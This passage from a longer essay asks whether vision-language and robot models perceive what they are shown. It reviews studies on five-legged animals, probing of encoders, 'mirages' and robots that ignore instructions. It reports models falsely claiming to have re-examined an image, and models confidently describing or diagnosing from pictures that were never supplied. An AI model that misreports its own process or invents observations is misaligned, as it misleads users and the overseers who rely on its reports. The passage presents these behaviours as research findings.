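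The tests do exclude things simpler than a thermostat, such as rocks and thermometers. A rock conveys information just as a thermometer does, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out, but nothing in a sun-warmed rock responds to its temperature in order to perform a task. A thermometer needs a person to read it, whereas a thermostat responds to the temperature by switching the heating on or off. But the thermostat objection would apply in full to any claim that use is sufficient for perception.

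The test also can't determine what the thermostat's state is about. All four interpretations of the two-state machine predict that pressing the strip will stop the current, since they agree about everything the machine does. A state with many uses leaves fewer interpretations open. If the state that the researchers swapped had been about Paris rather than France, swapping it might have changed the answer about the capital, but the answers about language and continent would have had no reason to change. Each additional use rules out some interpretations, as each of Dennett's additions to the thermostat did. When a network has no readable wiring diagram, the main thing interventions add to the philosophical criteria is a way to measure a state's integration by counting its uses.

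Even if a model uses a state in many ways, some rival interpretations of that state remain possible. The state might be about the word "France" and the words that usually accompany it, rather than the country, and every answer would change in the same way. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* calls for operations that are sensitive to what a state is about, not just to its position in a space of words. Swapping states inside a model that has only read text can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because the model has encountered France only through words.

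## Whether image and robot models act on what they are shown

A researcher can show a vision-language model a picture of a dog with five legs and ask how many legs the dog has. The model's training text about dogs favours the answer "four", so an answer of "five" would suggest that the model used the picture. Tests like this can distinguish a response to the thing shown from a response to the words that usually go with it, which is hard to do by swapping internal states in a model trained only on text.

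The method is to change one fact in the input, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output follows. For the dog, we can measure this by

*D* = P("five" | five legs shown) − P("five" | four legs shown)

If *D* is 1, the model always answers "five" when the picture shows five legs and never when it shows four. If *D* is 0, it answers "five" equally often in both cases. A model can be very accurate and still have a *D* of 0. For example, if one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs, a model that always answers "four" is right 99.99% of the time. A person who gets only a glimpse and is right 80% of the time about each kind of dog has a *D* of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

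When the answer doesn't follow the picture, there are three possible explanations:

- **Not encoded:** nothing inside the model varies with the number of legs, so the model doesn't even register it.
- **Encoded but unused:** an internal state varies with the number of legs, but the answer doesn't depend on that state. The model registers the number without the integration that some philosophers require for perception.
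- **Overridden by expectation:** the model can use what the picture shows, but what it has learned about dogs outweighs it. This bears on whether perception must depend on the current stimulus, as the night watchman's "gate shut" entries do not.

*From Perception to Cognition* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such models, counts both poor extraction of visual information and poor matching of it to the question as failures of perception. The two are better kept separate here, because a criterion based on integration is informative only when the model has the information.

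### Five-legged animals

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, on pictures of 91 animals to which an image generator had added a leg. The 68 mammals had five legs and the 23 birds had three. When asked to count the legs, the models were right 2% of the time on average, and 94% of their wrong answers were the usual number for the animal.

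The researchers also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids of marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The models' mean accuracy across all seven kinds of picture was 17%. GPT-5, which came out later, scored 31% overall but only 5% on legs, and Grok-4 scored 18% and 3%.

All five original models scored 100% on unaltered pictures of the familiar subjects. This is weak evidence that they can count what they see, because a model could give the usual number without using the picture. The results on the grids suggest that difficulty with counting is part of the problem. Vo and colleagues invented these patterns, so the models couldn't have learned in training how many marks a cell should contain, yet the models were right only 22% of the time. More than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells, so a model's expectation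 can also come from the picture.

Removing the background raised mean accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%, which is the best evidence that familiar subjects trigger the usual answers. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. GPT-4.1 improved from 10% to 61% at counting legs when the researchers gave it labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. However, a model that has just read about a five-legged cat could use this hint to answer "five" without looking at the image.

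Optical illusions produce a similar mistake. In 2024, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed models pictures that resembled famous illusions but contained no illusion, such as circles that looked different in size and really were. Many models treated them as illusions, a mistake he called the illusion-illusion. Vo and colleagues found that models correctly judged 78% of original illusions but 24% of versions altered to reverse the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7, by contrast, did better on the altered versions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models give the same answer after the picture changes.

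The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. A model that has read about the figure may make nearly the opposite mistake, answering that the lines are equal even when one is plainly longer. The model's answer is based on what it has learned about the figure, whereas a person's experience depends on the stimulus and how the visual system processes it.

### Why the animals' legs go uncounted

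To test whether a model's internal activity contained information about the extra leg, Vo and colleagues trained probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. A probe trained on the output of the vision encoder, the network that turns the picture into vectors, distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy. Accuracy was still 89% when the probe was trained on the last layer of the language model.

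The full model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, so it was not guessing at random, even though its overall accuracy was 49.7%. If half the test pictures showed four legs, that accuracy implies that it also answered "four" for about 99% of those, so its *D* was close to zero.

The probe may have detected traces of editing rather than the extra leg, because the five-legged animals were made by editing pictures with an image generator. This is less of a concern with plain rectangles, where the probe told five from four 99% of the time and the full model was right 66% of the time. Few people would expect a group of rectangles to have four members rather than five, so this gap is more likely to come from a failure to use information than from a strong expectation. With animals, the model's expectation of four legs probably made the same weakness worse.

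An expectation doesn't have to be irrational to override a picture. Suppose again that one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs, and that a quick look gives evidence that favours five legs over four by 100 to 1. The odds of five legs are then

(1 / 9,999) × 100 ≈ 1 to 100

and "four" is still the better answer. If a longer look gives evidence that favours five by a million to 1, the odds become about 100 to 1 in favour of five. A perceiver can therefore reasonably misjudge a strange dog at a glance, but clearer evidence should change its mind. The pictures in these experiments were clear enough for people to count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

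### Information that never reaches the answer

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap between what an encoder provides and what a model answers. On six tasks that depend heavily on vision, such as judging depth or matching a reference point to one of four labelled points, the open models tested did much worse than a direct readout of their own encoders and often scored close to chance.

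Of the three explanations the researchers considered, the one that fitted best was that the language model makes poor use of the visual information. Retraining the language model improved the answers more than retraining the encoder or the projector, which converts the encoder's vectors for the language model. Probes at every layer did about as well as the encoder, which suggests that the visual information doesn't fade as it passes through the model. The wording of the questions was probably not the main problem either, because training up to ten extra vectors to put before the prompt helped only a little.

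This resembles the camera system whose software keeps a list of people and cars that the rest of the system never uses. By the integration criterion, the models don't perceive the properties they fail to use, even if the encoder records them accurately.

*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) supports this diagnosis with a task that vision scientists have long given to people, judging how far a surface slants away from the viewer by how its texture changes. Probes of the visual components of four models suggest that the problem starts where visual information passes to the language model. The models included LLaVA-1.5 and a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, so the result may not apply to much larger ones. Models did reasonably well after researchers trained them on these pictures and this task.

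That success suggests that an encoder's "unused" information shows only that the model fails to perceive a particular property, and further training might change that. A probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of examples of the exact question it will have to answer, and the model usually isn't. Similarly, when a medical student looks at a chest X-ray, her retinas may carry everything a radiologist would need to spot a small tumour, but she can't yet use it, so she sees the X-ray without seeing the tumour.

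An intervention can show that a model can use the information without such training. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that a model's deeper layers often attend to the right part of a picture even when its answer is wrong. Masking the picture to emphasise the parts those layers attended to raised accuracy in four families of models (LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL) with no retraining. However, masking also removes distractions, as deleting the background did for the five-legged animals, so accuracy may have risen because the models had less misleading information rather than better access to what they already had.

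### When the information really is missing

The clearest cases of missing information occur when the camera misses a detail or software shrinks the picture. If software reduces a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 400, a wire 5 pixels wide becomes half a pixel wide and may vanish. If it does, no later layer can recover it. This limits what a model can perceive, just as the spacing of cells in the retina limits what a person can see, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't perceive larger things.

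It is harder to show that an encoder has lost something visible in the picture. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes probes of 14 encoders, ten of them from models whose answers the researchers had tested. To see how well a probe could do by chance, they retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. When a probe trained on the real answers did no better than this, they concluded only that it had recovered little, because the encoder might have kept the information in a form the probe couldn't read.

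*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B to predict which of two objects was closer. The probe was right 74% of the time before the projector and 99.7% of the time where the vectors entered the language model. If the projector had no other source of information about the picture, it must have made existing information easier to read. Someone who tested only the encoder could have wrongly concluded that it had lost the information in a quarter of the cases. The probe's accuracy fell sharply when the picture was replaced and the question stayed the same, so it wasn't just using the fact that cups are usually nearer than sofas.

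A model can give poor answers about depth even when information about depth is this easy to read. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) reports that every open and commercial model it tested was near chance at judging which object was closer, and that changes in the wording affected the answers significantly more than changes in the picture did. The two studies used different scenes, so we can't subtract one score from the other, but together they suggest that models often judge depth poorly because they fail to use the information.

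Some failures fall between cases where a model lacks the information and cases where it has the information but doesn't use it. *SemVink* (2025) describes pictures with content hidden in the large-scale structure of a scene. Models missed this content at full resolution but recognised it when the researchers shrank the picture. The original contained at least as much information as the smaller copy, but the many vectors representing its background detail apparently drew the models' attention away from the overall pattern. People also sometimes have to step back or squint to see what is in a picture, and this isn't taken as evidence that they can't see.

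### Describing pictures that nobody supplied

An even simpler test is to remove the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about pictures in 20 subject areas without attaching the pictures. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind testers often use, most did so 90 to 100% of the time. The researchers call these descriptions mirages.

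Mirages can be dangerous in medicine. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from scans and skin photographs that didn't exist, it reported a disease more often than it described a normal result or gave no diagnosis. A patient whose photograph failed to upload might receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard sets of questions, with and without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the pictures, partly through lucky guesses. A model that scored 80% on yes-or-no questions with the pictures and guessed at random without them would still be right half the time, and so would keep 63% of its accuracy.

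But luck can't explain everything. A small language model was trained on questions about chest X-rays without being shown a single X-ray. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, so the questions evidently contained clues. GPT-5.1 also did worse when told that there was no picture and asked to guess than when allowed to proceed as though there were one. Checking a test by asking a model to guess may therefore underestimate how much the model can answer without seeing anything.

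A mirage is output that doesn't depend on a current visual stimulus, so it isn't perception. Something similar happens in Anton's syndrome, in which people blinded by brain damage deny that they are blind and describe what is supposedly in front of them. Their descriptions don't show that they see, but they also give us no reason to doubt that other people can see the rooms they describe.

We therefore can't infer from mirages that models ignore the pictures they do receive. Someone who knows that most bananas are yellow may still look at the banana in her hand before telling you its colour. To find out whether a model uses a picture, a researcher has to change the picture in a way that should change the answer.

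Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect mirages even when a picture was present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture. They then trained probes on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. The probes distinguished a mirage-like response from another response to nearly the same question 96 to 97% of the time for one set of radiology questions, and 71 to 76% for harder medical questions. These figures come from probes on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of the model uses and updates.

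Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages may sometimes come from the wording of the question and sometimes from an internal state like the one a real picture would produce, which would be closer to a hallucination than to a guess. They leave the causal test to future work. Their evidence is also incomplete, because their labels don't distinguish a model that ignored a picture from one that used it to confirm the answer it would have given anyway. They found no sign of the difference in the encoder or the projector, so a model that forms a false picture probably does so later.

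A model's own account doesn't settle whether it acted on what it was shown, either. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites work by Shi and colleagues in which models wrote that they had looked at an image again when they had not. In *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, Sminchisescu (2026) warns more generally against confusing verbal description with perception, because a fluent description may come from what is usually true of such scenes.

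### When the answer follows the picture

Models are much better at reporting an unexpected colour, such as a purple banana, than an unexpected number of legs, such as a dog with five. For *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave objects in photographs unexpected colours. Six open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Idefics and Phi families reported the colour shown in 64 to 79% of the clear pictures. If they would almost never call an ordinary banana purple, their *D* for this change is roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

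Expectation still affected the answers. The researchers asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" Naming the banana made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown. As the researchers reduced the colour in the photographs, the word's relative influence grew in five of the six models, much as a sensible perceiver would rely more on its expectations in poor light.

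In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar measured how much weight models give to a picture when a sentence contradicts it. The picture showed a blurred marker on a ruled line, and the sentence gave a range for the marker's position. The researchers could vary the precision of each source by changing the width of the blur or the range. They first measured each model's errors with one source at a time, then used those errors to calculate how much weight an ideal observer would give the picture.

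All six models gave the picture more weight when the ideal weight was higher, but they adjusted too little. When the ideal weight rose by 0.10, the models' actual weight rose by between 0.011 and 0.082 on the stricter of two calculations. Between 39 and 78% of the answers repeated the midpoint of the range in the sentence, so an average weight of 0.3 might mean that a model copied the sentence seven times out of ten and read the picture the other three. A person who combines two uncertain sources would usually give an answer between them.

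Models also do well on some ordinary judgements about simulated scenes. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, changed one factor at a time and asked models and people the same kinds of question. The best models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, compared object sizes with 92 to 100% accuracy, against 93% for people. They were much worse at combining several views of a scene, where none exceeded 70% and people scored over 90%.

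Movement was harder still, with nearly all the models close to chance at telling one path of motion from another. Models also tended to judge blue objects to be faster than green ones. This error is the opposite of the missed leg, because the answer changed when it should have stayed the same. To perceive speed, a system must make judgements that depend on the speed and are reasonably independent of the colour.

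Changing a model's internal activity provides a different kind of evidence. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* found features in LLaVA-1.5 that encode an object's position in the picture.

The 2026 paper reports that shifting these features towards a greater height made the answer "above" more likely and "below" less likely, as expected if the features represent height. The shift also changed the model's answers about which object was in front. Things farther away on flat ground usually appear higher in a photograph, so the model may have used height in the picture as a rough guide to depth. It responded to something in the picture but didn't keep height and depth separate.

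A model may recognise what is in a picture without connecting it to everything it knows. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report in *Too Late to Recall* that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models they are built on. They argue that the model has to work out what the picture shows before it can look up facts about it. For example, a model might recognise a famous tower but fail to say when it was built, even though it would have given the date if someone had typed the tower's name.

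### Robots that ignore an instruction

Researchers can test a model by how it moves a robot, without relying on what it writes. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Xie and Alanwar tested two vision-language-action models on it by keeping the scene the same and replacing the instruction with one for a different task that was possible there.

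In the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the same scene allows ten goals, so the robot can identify its task only from the instruction. A model called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the robot could learn in training to recognise the task from the scene. There OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction at most 1% of the time and did the scene's usual task 97 to 100% of the time. It did the usual task just as well when the instruction was gibberish.

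A newer model, π0.5, ignored the instruction less completely. On LIBERO-Object it did the new task in 28% of trials, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The difference between the two models suggests that this failure depends on training and isn't inevitable when a robot learns from pictures and words.

OpenVLA-OFT fails to use language on LIBERO-Object, so something in the picture must determine which task the robot does. But the picture might contribute very little. A robot that has memorised ten movements, one for each scene, needs only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information from its camera to choose between them. To locate a cup to the nearest centimetre on a table 50 cm square, it would need to distinguish 2,500 positions, which takes log₂ 2,500, or about 11.3 bits. A robot that only chooses between memorised movements recognises the scene but doesn't perceive where the cup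 is.

The way to tell these robots apart is to move the cup and measure

*k* = change in where the gripper goes / change in where the cup is

If the cup moves 10 cm, *k* is 1 when the gripper's destination moves 10 cm in the same direction, and 0 when the robot repeats its learned movement and closes its gripper on empty air. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, two sets of altered LIBERO tasks from 2025, test for this kind of weakness by changing the objects and their starting positions, among other things. LIBERO-PRO reports that some models kept making a learned grasping movement after something irrelevant had replaced the target.

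Degrading the camera image gives weaker evidence than moving the cup. On LIBERO-Goal, degrading the image cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 11%, so the model wasn't just replaying movements without using its camera. But a badly degraded image may also disrupt a network because it differs from anything in the training data, much as setting an internal state to zero can. Moving the cup keeps the image normal and lets researchers predict precisely what the robot should do.

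Researchers can also steer these models by changing their internal activity. In 2025, Bear Häon and colleagues did this with activity they had linked to ideas such as speed and direction, and it altered how a robot arm moved. But making a robot move faster doesn't show whether it has located the cup. To test that, a researcher would need to change the state that supposedly represents the cup's position and check whether the gripper goes to the new position.

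A reliable visual cue may also have no effect on what a robot learns to do. Xie and Alanwar added a coloured square to every training picture for LIBERO-Goal, using a different colour for each task. After training, removing the square or changing its colour made almost no difference, and when the square and the instruction conflicted, the robot followed the instruction 92% of the time. The instruction already specified the task, so the model could learn the right movements without using the square.

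### What people miss

People also fail to report things in plain view. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked viewers to count the passes in a film of people playing with a basketball. About half failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues hid a picture of a gorilla in lung scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists searching the scans for signs of cancer missed it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

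If nobody reports a gorilla when there isn't one, the film's viewers as a group have a *D* of about 0.5. The people who missed the gorilla could see the ball and the players well enough to count the passes, so we don't conclude that they were blind. Their mistake is much like a model's failure to use information that its encoder contains.

People's expectations mislead them too. A fluent reader takes longer to name the colour of green ink when it spells "red". Xie and Alanwar compare this with their robots, in which a skill already learned in training can crowd out another source of information. But people can still get the colour right, whereas a model that copies a sentence about the marker's position has stopped using the picture for that answer.

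The main difference is that people recover from such mistakes more easily than the models do. Viewers who learn about the gorilla and watch the film again see it at once. Vo and colleagues report that people with limited viewing time scored between about 45% and 96% on the altered pictures, and that a little more time greatly improved their leg counts. When the researchers asked five models to check their answers, accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. Tools for cropping and enlarging pictures raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23% to 25%, partly because it used them on just 30% of the questions.

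This comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. A person who looks again gets new light on the retina and can move closer, but Zhou and colleagues point out that most vision-language models encode a picture once and then work from that encoding. Asking such a model to look again is more like asking someone to think harder about a picture she has just put away. A fairer comparison would use a system that can take a new picture from a better position, as many robots can.

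### How much failure perceiving allows

A system can perceive one property and fail to perceive another, so no error rate marks the point at which it stops perceiving. A person who can't tell red from green may confuse ripe and unripe tomatoes but still see their shapes. Sminchisescu likewise argues that a bat, a person and a driverless car can share surroundings without perceiving the same features of them. We should therefore ask what a model perceives and under what conditions, and expect different answers for the colour of a banana, the number of a dog's legs and the path of a moving ball.

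The kind of error a system makes matters more than the number of errors. If it errs more often as the light gets worse, or only when the evidence is weak and its expectation strong, its errors are like those of a human perceiver. If its answer stays the same however clear the picture becomes, it isn't perceiving the property it was asked about, even if the answer is nearly always right. A single test can't establish that a model doesn't perceive a property, because the model may be able to use the information when given a better question or a different background.

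A high *D* isn't enough for perception either. A working thermostat almost always sends a current when the room is cold and almost never when it is warm, so its *D* for temperature is close to 1, higher than any of these models scored with the purple banana.
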